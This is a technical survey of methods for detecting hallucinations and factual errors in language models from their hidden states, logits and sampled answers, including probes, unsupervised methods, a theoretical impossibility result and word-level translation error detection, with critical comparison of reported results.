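Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It was the starting point for much of the later work. Despite the paper's title, SAPLMA detects false statements rather than lies. Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in sentence patterns from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing 1 with 34 from another row makes it false.

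A small neural network with three hidden layers classified the sentences as true or false from the hidden states of two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. The network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. Half of the sentences were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With OPT, the best layer gave an average accuracy of 71%, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. With Llama 2, the average was 83%, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Asking OPT directly whether a sentence was true, with a few examples in the prompt, gave only 54%.

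In this test, the models only read prepared sentences. To see whether the method works on a model's own errors, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT continue from true statements, which produced 245 factual claims, about half of them true. SAPLMA's accuracy on these was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer, although its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. Its scores ranked the claims fairly well, but the standard threshold of 0.5 was too low, so SAPLMA classified about 70% of them as true.

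Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold. For the best layer, a sentence now needed an average score of about 0.88 to count as true. Accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71%, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points because only about 170 sentences remained. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain.

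### Reading the answer itself

SAPLMA uses the hidden state at the end of a sentence, but Orgad and colleagues found that probes work better on the words that state the answer, which they call the exact answer tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They found these tokens with simple matching or a language model, then trained logistic regressions on hidden states from different positions and layers. The table gives AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of two models, at the best layer for each position. Winobias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to when gender stereotypes suggest the wrong person.

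| Error score | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, Winobias | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer (no probe) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

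A probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so it can only detect that the model is likely to fail on this kind of question. It would give the same score whether the model went on to answer "Hartford" or "Boston". The signal weakens as the model writes the words leading up to the answer, peaks at the exact answer, then drops and partly recovers towards the end of the response. Probes usually worked best on middle and later layers.

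The probe did not always outperform token probabilities. In the base versions of both models, the lowest token probability within the exact answer did about as well on TriviaQA as the probe at the exact answer (0.85 and 0.84 for Mistral, 0.82 for both with Llama 3). Post-training may distort token probabilities more than it distorts the information in the hidden states, but two pairs of models are too few to establish this.

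### Types of error, and better answers left unused

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained a probe for each pattern, using the hidden states from a single answer, which the model generated by always choosing the most probable token.

| Pattern among the 30 answers | AUROC (range over four models) |
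|---|---|
| Refuses to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

A probe can therefore detect from one hidden state that a model would give many different answers to a question, without repeated sampling. The probes were much worse at identifying questions to which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy is also poor at detecting these errors. The table shows how well a probe separates one pattern from all the others, so it does not directly measure how many errors of each type a detector would catch.

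In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the error probe to score all 30 answers to a question and selected the one rated most likely to be right. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA, Winobias and the maths problems. The gains were small for questions that Mistral usually answered correctly, but sometimes reached 30 to 40 percentage points when its answers were mostly wrong, split between competing options or widely scattered. They conclude that a model's hidden states can indicate the right answer even when the model usually writes a wrong one.

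The largest gains partly follow from how the questions were grouped. If more than half of the 30 answers are the same wrong one, a majority vote always fails, so no other method can do worse. The improvement on whole datasets is stronger evidence, because those also include questions where the probe could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled answers, so the choice did not depend on the model alone.

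Azaria and Mitchell describe one way a model could write an error that its later hidden states reveal. A model chooses each token before it has worked out the rest of the sentence. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible beginning, since Pluto was once classified as the smallest planet, but few endings would make the sentence true. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The finished sentence contains information that the model lacked when it chose "smallest".

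### Following the changes between layers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, look at what each layer changes instead of reading one hidden state. If x is the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ, and x′ is its hidden state after the layer before, the update is

Δx = x − x′ = a + m

where a comes from the attention heads and m from the feed-forward network. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks add knowledge stored in the model's weights, whereas attention only passes on what is already in the text. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which of the two dominates each update. Comparing the sizes of a and m could mislead, because the feed-forward network receives a as part of its input and may only reinforce it.

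They compare two sets of shares instead. One is the token's attention to the tokens in its context, averaged over heads. For the other, they measure how far the update points in the direction of each context token's hidden state xⱼ,

pⱼ = (Δx · xⱼ) / ‖xⱼ‖

and turn these values into shares with the softmax function. Here ‖xⱼ‖ is the length of the vector xⱼ. The ICR score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, P and Q:

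JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ/Mⱼ), with M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose a token divides its attention between two context tokens in shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 0 if the update has the same shares and 0.37 if the shares are reversed. The maximum is 0.69. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score to mean that the feed-forward network supplied most of the update, but the score measures only the mismatch between the attention shares and the update's shares.

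Averaging over tokens leaves one score per layer. A network with fewer than 16,000 weights learns from labelled answers which pattern of scores indicates an error. SAPLMA's network has about 1.1 million weights when its input is a hidden state of 4,096 numbers (the paper gives 110,000).

Across three models and four datasets, the ICR probe had an average AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.763 for SAPLMA, and scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons. SAPLMA did better on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.823 against 0.768) and Llama 3 (0.765 against 0.733). With Gemma 2, replacing the attention shares with equal ones lowered AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the signal came from the direction of the updates. The ICR probe is compact, but its modest lead over SAPLMA does not show that it beats a well-tuned linear probe.

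### Simple and complex probes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested whether complicated probe designs are worthwhile. They ran prepared right and wrong responses from three datasets through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained every probe on the same stored hidden states. The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine model-dataset combinations.

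| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, five layers averaged | 0.954 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.952 |
| Small neural network, best layer | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | 0.941 |
| CLAP, a published probe that combines layers with attention | 0.928 |
| SAPLMA's network | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression, last layer | 0.918 |
| Best of the special designs | 0.890 |
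| Worst of the special designs | 0.680 |

Logistic regression beat all eleven special designs that have a score within a single dataset. A twelfth only aligns the hidden states of two datasets. Not all the designs were serious competitors, because Lee and colleagues built them to test particular ideas, and several discard most of the hidden state. One keeps only 12 numbers describing how the hidden state's length changes across layers. The version based on the ICR probe uses the lengths and angles of hidden states in neighbouring layers, not the ICR score.

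The small neural network is a fairer test because it uses the same hidden states and could learn curved boundaries between right and wrong. Its score never differed from that of logistic regression by more than 0.002. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, likewise found that nonlinear probes rarely gained more than 0.01. The table shows that choosing a good layer matters more than adding complexity. The strength of the L2 penalty also matters. In a test on instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty raised one last-layer probe's score from 0.889 to 0.921, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a new design look better than it is.

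Lee and colleagues explain the result by the difference between the mean hidden states of the two classes, δ = μ(wrong) − μ(right). Measuring how far a hidden state lies along δ gives an AUROC of 0.834, and removing δ lowers the detection AUROC to 0.499. This drop to chance is less informative than it looks, because removing δ makes the two means equal, which leaves a linear classifier with almost nothing to use, whatever the data. Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 closes if the probe also accounts for how the numbers in a hidden state vary together and gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within each class.

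The main limitation is that the models did not write the responses. In a pilot study, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5 answer 817 questions itself. The direction δ from the prepared responses had an AUROC of 0.477 on these answers, no better than guessing. A linear probe trained on these answers might still have worked, but Lee and colleagues did not report one.

Salehmohamed and colleagues did use a model's own answers and found that small transformer probes outperformed simpler networks. But their simplest probe averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens, which dilutes a signal concentrated in a few answer tokens. Neither study compares a complex probe with a well-tuned linear one at the exact answer tokens, so it is unclear how much complexity helps there.

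### Information that a model may not use

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information that predicts the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several reasons why this is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. A flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One check is to shuffle the labels and train again, since a probe can then succeed only by memorising. When Azaria and Mitchell did this, accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, so SAPLMA's network could memorise some of the labels, but not enough to explain its results. Belinkov also notes that probes can extract much information from untrained networks with random weights.

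The information may also come from reading the text rather than from generating it. *Grounding Probes* detects hallucinations from the hidden states of a separate observer model, which reads a response that another model may have written. This can work well, but it doesn't show whether the writing model's own states contained any sign of the error. The same caution applies to SAPLMA's main test and to the comparison by Lee and colleagues, because the models there read prepared text.

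A model may not use information about its errors even when its own hidden states contain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. This doesn't matter for an error detector, which needs only a reliable correlation, but it does matter for the claim that a model "knows" it is wrong, if knowing means that the information can influence what the model writes.

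To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues shifted Qwen2.5's hidden states along δ while it answered multiple-choice questions. The answers became less truthful when they strengthened δ and more truthful when they removed it. This is evidence that δ, or something closely related to it, affects the model's answers.

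Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truth probe in more detail using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Gemma 2 9B classified factual statements as true or false under instructions to answer deceptively. Only 22 of the 200 features that weighed most in the probe were also among the 200 to which Gemma's answer was most sensitive.

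Removing up to 54 of the shared features changed as many as 27% of Gemma's answers. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%. The changes did not make Gemma more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers switched from true to false and 4 switched the other way. A probe can therefore rely heavily on features that have little effect on what the model writes, even when it also uses some that have a larger effect.

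## Reading hidden states without labelled errors

Probes learn from labels that are expensive to collect for every new model and subject, and that don't exist for questions no person can answer. Several groups have therefore looked for errors in hidden states without using labels. Their methods rely instead on assumptions about how right and wrong answers differ, which vary from method to method. Many still use a few labels to choose a layer, a threshold or another setting.

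### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method based on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS takes yes-or-no questions without their answers and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same text ending in "No". It then runs the model on both texts and saves the hidden state at the last token of each.

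The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻)]² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)² }

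The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25. The final probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.15 in the first example.

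Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment that made half of them "Yes", and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. CCS sometimes stayed accurate even when the model's own answers got worse. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS using the encoder's hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But with decoder states, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop of 7.5 points compared with the model's 9.5.

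The loss doesn't determine which answer the probe treats as true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses labels for only one choice, and they describe a way to avoid it in principle. They also balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common, which requires labels and makes the task easier than on ordinary outputs, where the share of errors is unknown. They mostly used the last layer, and chose between encoder and decoder states largely by the unsupervised loss.

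### Truth or the most prominent feature

The CCS loss is low for any feature that behaves consistently across the two texts, whether or not it relates to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any division of the questions into two groups, such as those with an even or an odd number of words, a probe has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 in one group, and the reverse in the other. They also prove that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any CCS probe can be turned into one that has the same loss but classifies the questions in any way we choose.

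The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, since a linear probe can only find features that the hidden states represent linearly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With these words added, CCS classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, instead produced probes that separated the two words perfectly.

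A more realistic version added the opinion of a character named Alice, again chosen at random. CCS learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In another test, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating her opinion on each text, and almost half of the probes learned her view on the texts it applied to.

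Simpler methods made the same mistakes. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, does nearly as well as CCS on ordinary prompts (70.1% in the original comparison) and also picked up "Banana" and Alice. This suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the logic in its loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes the most prominent difference left after removing the one between "Yes" and "No" is the one between true and false. This is often the case on a clean dataset, but it can't be checked without labels.

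### Directions in unlabelled answers

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) explicitly relies on errors being prominent in the hidden states. It assumes that most of a model's answers are right and that the wrong ones lie further from the average along a few main directions. The method needs a large set of the model's own answers, such as those a chatbot produces in normal use, but nobody has to mark them as right or wrong.

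HaloScope saves the hidden state at the last token of each answer and subtracts the average over all answers. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions v₁, v₂, … along which these centred states f vary most. The suspicion score of an answer is

ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²

where k is the number of directions and σⱼ measures how much the whole set varies along direction j. Because of the square, an answer far out on either side is suspect. Answers with ζ above a threshold T become the presumed errors, the rest become the presumed correct answers, and a small neural network learns to separate them. This network detects errors better than ζ alone, even though some of its training labels are wrong.

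The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Du and colleagues trained CCS on the model's own answers here, which mostly helped it.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| CCS | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |

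On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same kind of network trained on real labels scored 0.810, compared with 0.786 for HaloScope. The test set has only about 200 questions, too few to distinguish these scores reliably, but HaloScope clearly achieves much of the benefit of training on labels.

The method still uses some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 question–answer pairs with known correctness to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold T. They also compared places within a layer to read the activations, and chose the block's final output for Llama and the feed-forward output for another model, OPT. The AUROC figures in that comparison are the same as those in the main results, so they appear to have made this choice using the test questions. For OPT on TruthfulQA, the choice changed the AUROC by 0.04.

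The objection to CCS applies here too. The main directions in a mixed set of answers could separate long answers from short ones, or history from sport, instead of correct from incorrect. With 100 labelled answers, one can at least discard the layers and settings for which this happens. Someone with no labels would have to assume that the directions separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The spread of several answers

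*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to the same question and measures how far apart their hidden states are. Like semantic entropy, the method is based on the assumption that a model gives varying answers when it doesn't know. Using the hidden states removes the need for a second model to judge which answers agree in meaning.

Each answer is represented by the hidden state at its last token in the middle layer. From the K answers, INSIDE computes a K-by-K covariance matrix Σ, which records how similar each pair of hidden states is. The error score, called EigenScore, is

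E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI and measure the variation along separate directions. The constant α = 0.001 keeps them above zero. If the answers are identical, all but one eigenvalue equal 0.001 and the score is very low. Each additional direction in which the answers differ raises the score.

One example in the paper is a question about where the body absorbs iron best. LLaMA's ten samples named the small intestine, the liver and fatty tissue, among others. Their score was −1.40 (the printed values match base-10 logarithms), above the cut-off of −1.74, so INSIDE flagged the answer, "in the small intestine". The flag counts as a success in the evaluation because the reference answer is the duodenum, although the duodenum is part of the small intestine.

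For another question, LLaMA correctly answered "electors" ten times, and the score was −2.63. Asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, it named the Detroit Red Wings every time. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens, but the score was again −2.63. Like semantic entropy, INSIDE therefore fails to detect a wrong answer that the model always repeats.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping extreme activations in the second-to-last layer while the model writes, because they suspect that such activations make a model overconfident. Clipping raised the AUROC of EigenScore by about 0.01, but repeated errors remain, as in the Red Wings example.

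With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about given texts, compared with 0.748 for lexical similarity. The two were closer on Natural Questions, at 0.765 and 0.738, and on TriviaQA perplexity was slightly better than EigenScore. In tests by Du and colleagues, EigenScore was no better than guessing on TruthfulQA (0.519) and TyDi QA (0.464).

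EigenScore has no trained weights, and AUROC needs no cut-off. But Chen and colleagues set the −1.74 cut-off in the examples by comparing scores with known verdicts. They used the middle layer throughout. When they compared layers on answers of known correctness, those near the middle worked best, and early and final ones were much worse. A new user can use the middle layer without any labels, but the main evidence for that choice comes from labelled results.

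### The shape of a single answer

The same calculation works on the tokens of one answer. If H holds the hidden states of its m tokens, the hidden score is (1/m) log det(HHᵀ), which is high when the hidden states point in many directions. Matrix entropy also uses the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, but measures how evenly the variation is divided among the directions. Both scores rest on the assumption that the hidden states of hallucinated text are more spread out.

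Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B read prepared answers with particular faults. For multiplication problems such as 46 × 53, both scores separated badly wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.92. When the answer repeated itself with contradictory numbers, matrix entropy detected nearly every case, but the hidden score, which is computed from the same eigenvalues, had an AUROC of 0.00, meaning that every such answer scored as safer than a correct one. This is probably because repetition makes the hidden states more alike.

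The researchers reported the best of 32 layers each time, and choosing that layer requires labels. The last layers were best for multiplication, while middle layers were usually best for dates of historical events. When multiplication, history and counting questions were mixed, the hidden score's AUROC for wrong answers fell to 0.57, because the score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

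Yeats and colleagues fixed much of this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of altered copies, made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer. They measured how many standard deviations the original score was from the copies' average. This removed differences between subjects and raised the AUROC on the mixed questions to 0.96, even for small errors. The assumption is now that a right answer's score stands out from those of its altered copies. Numbers suit this method well, since an answer that is off by one has the right answer among its copies. The choice of alternatives is less clear for a sentence about a person's career.

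### Predicting the sampling score

*Semantic Entropy Probes* moves the compute-intensive sampling to the training stage. For each training question, the model writes one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the program saves a hidden state. The model then samples ten more answers, and the program computes their semantic entropy.

The entropy then has to become a label, high or low. The dividing line γ is the one that minimises

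Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

where H̄_low and H̄_high are the average entropies of the two groups. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the line falls between 0.3 and 1.5. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state. After that, one pass through the model is enough, and the probe can even read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

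None of these steps uses a reference answer. The paper takes its questions from standard datasets but ignores their answers during training, so any suitable questions would do. Finding which layer detects errors best would require labels.

Because the probe is trained on semantic entropy, it also learns to treat a wrong answer as safe when the model always repeats it. According to the paper, probes trained on entropy transferred better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but did not match the much slower sampling methods.

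### Errors as out-of-distribution events

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify such inputs. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply two of its methods to language models by treating the choice of each token as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes. The methods need only a single answer from the model and no training.

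They use the last hidden state z and the matrix that turns it into logits, in which each token v has its own row w_v. If ĉ is the token with the highest logit, the first score, NCI, is

NCI = cos(w_ĉ, z − μ) × ‖w_ĉ‖

where μ should be the average hidden state over the training data. Developers rarely release that data, so Liu and colleagues replace μ with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. For the Llama model they tested, this point is zero, and NCI reduces to the highest logit divided by the length of z.

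The other score, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before another token c overtook the favourite. With no constant terms in the logits, this distance is

D(c) = (logit of ĉ − logit of c) / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The method divides D(c) by the length of z − μ and averages the result over the k strongest alternatives. In an invented example, logits of 20 and 17 and two rows whose difference has length 1.5 give a distance of 2. If z − μ has length 50, the alternative contributes 0.04. The method averages both scores over all tokens of the answer, and low values suggest an error.

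Both scores measure how decisively the model chose its tokens. Despite the name, they don't measure whether a question resembles the training data. The assumption is again that errors come with uncertainty, and both scores are closely related to token probability. Unlike the softmax, they discard the length of the hidden state. fDBD also corrects for the similarity of tokens, so a small gap between the logits of "begin" and "start" counts for more if their rows are similar.

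The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B on commonsense questions (CSQA), school maths (GSM8K) and algebra (AQuA). The models reasoned step by step before answering. SelfCheckGPT checks whether sampled answers contradict each other.

| Score | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
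| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD, all tokens | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| fDBD, chosen k | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The method beats perplexity by 0.03 to 0.11 and takes almost no extra time. Liu and colleagues chose k on labelled training questions, but using all tokens instead lowers performance by at most about 0.01, so this method depends least on labels of those covered here. Its lead over the sampling methods is less certain, because those used only three samples and right answers can follow from very different chains of reasoning. More samples didn't help SelfCheckGPT on AQuA, but comparing only the final answers might have. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage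 can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

### A proof about learning from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could learn from correct statements alone in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setup, the truth is a set K of statements, and the detector knows a list of candidate sets, one of which is K. It sees the true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can also check whether any given statement belongs to G, the set of everything the language model can output. After each example, it guesses whether G contains a false statement. It succeeds if, for any K, G and order, its guesses are all right from some point on.

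They prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could work out K from the same examples. Researchers have studied that problem since E. Mark Gold's work in 1967, and it is impossible for most lists of candidates.

A small example shows why. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first n, for some unknown n. The language model can output every statement. An opponent shows the detector statement 1 over and over. If only statement 1 is true, the language model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually say so. The opponent then switches to statement 2 until the detector says so again, then to statement 3, and so on forever. In the end the opponent has shown every statement, so all are true and nothing is a hallucination, yet the detector has raised the alarm infinitely often. (The paper's own example, in which the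 candidates are the multiples of each whole number, is not in fact impossible. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies K.)

With labelled errors, detection is always possible. The detector eventually receives every statement, marked true or false, and reports an error as soon as one marked false belongs to G.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection fundamentally requires labelled errors. Their proof holds within their model, but it doesn't rule out any of the methods above, because the model differs from practice. Their detector has no access to probabilities or hidden states, and its examples are all true, while HaloScope and CCS learn from unlabelled mixtures of true and false text. It must also judge the whole language model perfectly, for every possible K and G, whereas a practical detector scores single answers and is useful if it ranks most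 errors above most correct answers.

The positive result is just as far from practice. It assumes unlimited time and data and correct labels, and it ignores prompts. The detector in the proof only looks up statements already marked as false, so it would not help with new statements. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate mistakes in the labels.

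## Locating the wrong words

Most of the scores covered so far rate a whole translation or answer, but someone correcting the text also needs to know which words are wrong. In an example from *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), the English sentence "I've wanted to fly since I was a child" is translated as "Ich wollte fliegen, da ich ein Kind war." The German "da" means "since" only in the sense of "because", so the translation gives childhood as the reason for the wish. The German is fluent, and a reader can find the error only by comparing it with the source.

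Translation researchers call this task word-level quality estimation or error span detection. Researchers who study general language models look instead for wrong entities, such as names, dates and references, or for wrong claims. A translation has to match a source text in the model's input, but a model answering from memory may never have had the information it needed to answer correctly.

### Scoring each word of a translation

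Sarti and colleagues compared fourteen methods on twelve language pairs. Ten are label-free scores taken from the translation model, and four are versions of a supervised detector. They used three open models' translations, which people had already corrected or annotated.

| Model | Parameters | Language pairs | Human labels | Tokens marked as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50 | 680 million | English into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese | One set of corrections | 34% |
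| NLLB | 3.3 billion | English into Dutch and Italian | Six sets of corrections per language | 17% |
| Aya 23 | 35 billion | English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian; Czech into Ukrainian | One set of marked errors | 5% |

The team ran each model over its own finished translation and recorded its internal values at every token. A token counted as an error if a person had changed or marked at least one of its characters.

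The simplest score is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the written token's probability. Surprisal and output entropy were among the 2020 quality scores, but here they are not averaged over the sentence. For mBART-50 and NLLB, the team also ran the model ten times with dropout and computed the mean and variance of each token's surprisal.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.3 in another. Its surprisal is 0.11 in the first run and 1.20 in the second, with a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.30. A token with a probability of 0.52 in both runs has the same mean but a variance of 0.

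Three more scores use the logit lens, which multiplies the hidden state of an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into logits. The result shows what the model would have predicted had it stopped at that layer. The first score is the surprisal of the written token at that layer. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer's prediction and the final one, which is large if later layers changed the prediction a lot. The third, prediction depth, is the earliest layer at which the written token ranks first. A token that ranks first only in the last layers should be less certain than one that does so early.

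The remaining label-free scores are the average entropy of the attention weights, their maximum entropy, and BLOOD, which measures how smoothly each layer transforms the hidden state.

The supervised detector is XCOMET, which reads the source and the translation and labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. It comes in two sizes, XL with 3.5 billion parameters and XXL with 10.7 billion. Sarti and colleagues used these labels as simple flags and built a graded score by adding the probabilities of the three error types.

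The table gives average precision (AP) and the best F1 that any threshold could achieve on the test labels. Random guessing would give an AP equal to the share of tokens marked as errors. In the human row, each editor's changes count as predictions of what the other five changed.

| Score | mBART-50, AP | NLLB, AP | NLLB, best F1 | Aya 23, AP | Aya 23, best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
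| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Output entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Dropout mean | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Dropout variance | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Logit lens surprisal, best layer | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Logit lens divergence, best layer | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Prediction depth | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
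| Attention entropy, average | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Attention entropy, highest | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| BLOOD, best layer | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 | – | – |
| XCOMET-XL, flags | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| XCOMET-XXL, flags | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| XCOMET-XL, graded | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| XCOMET-XXL, graded | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
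| Average human editor | – | 0.28 | 0.41 | – | – |

Dropout variance was the best label-free score wherever the team could compute it. Attention entropy and BLOOD were close to guessing, and the intermediate layers added almost nothing to the final probabilities. In the 2020 tests on whole translations, variance had done much worse than the dropout mean, possibly because it was the variance of a sentence average, in which the fluctuations of single tokens partly cancel out.

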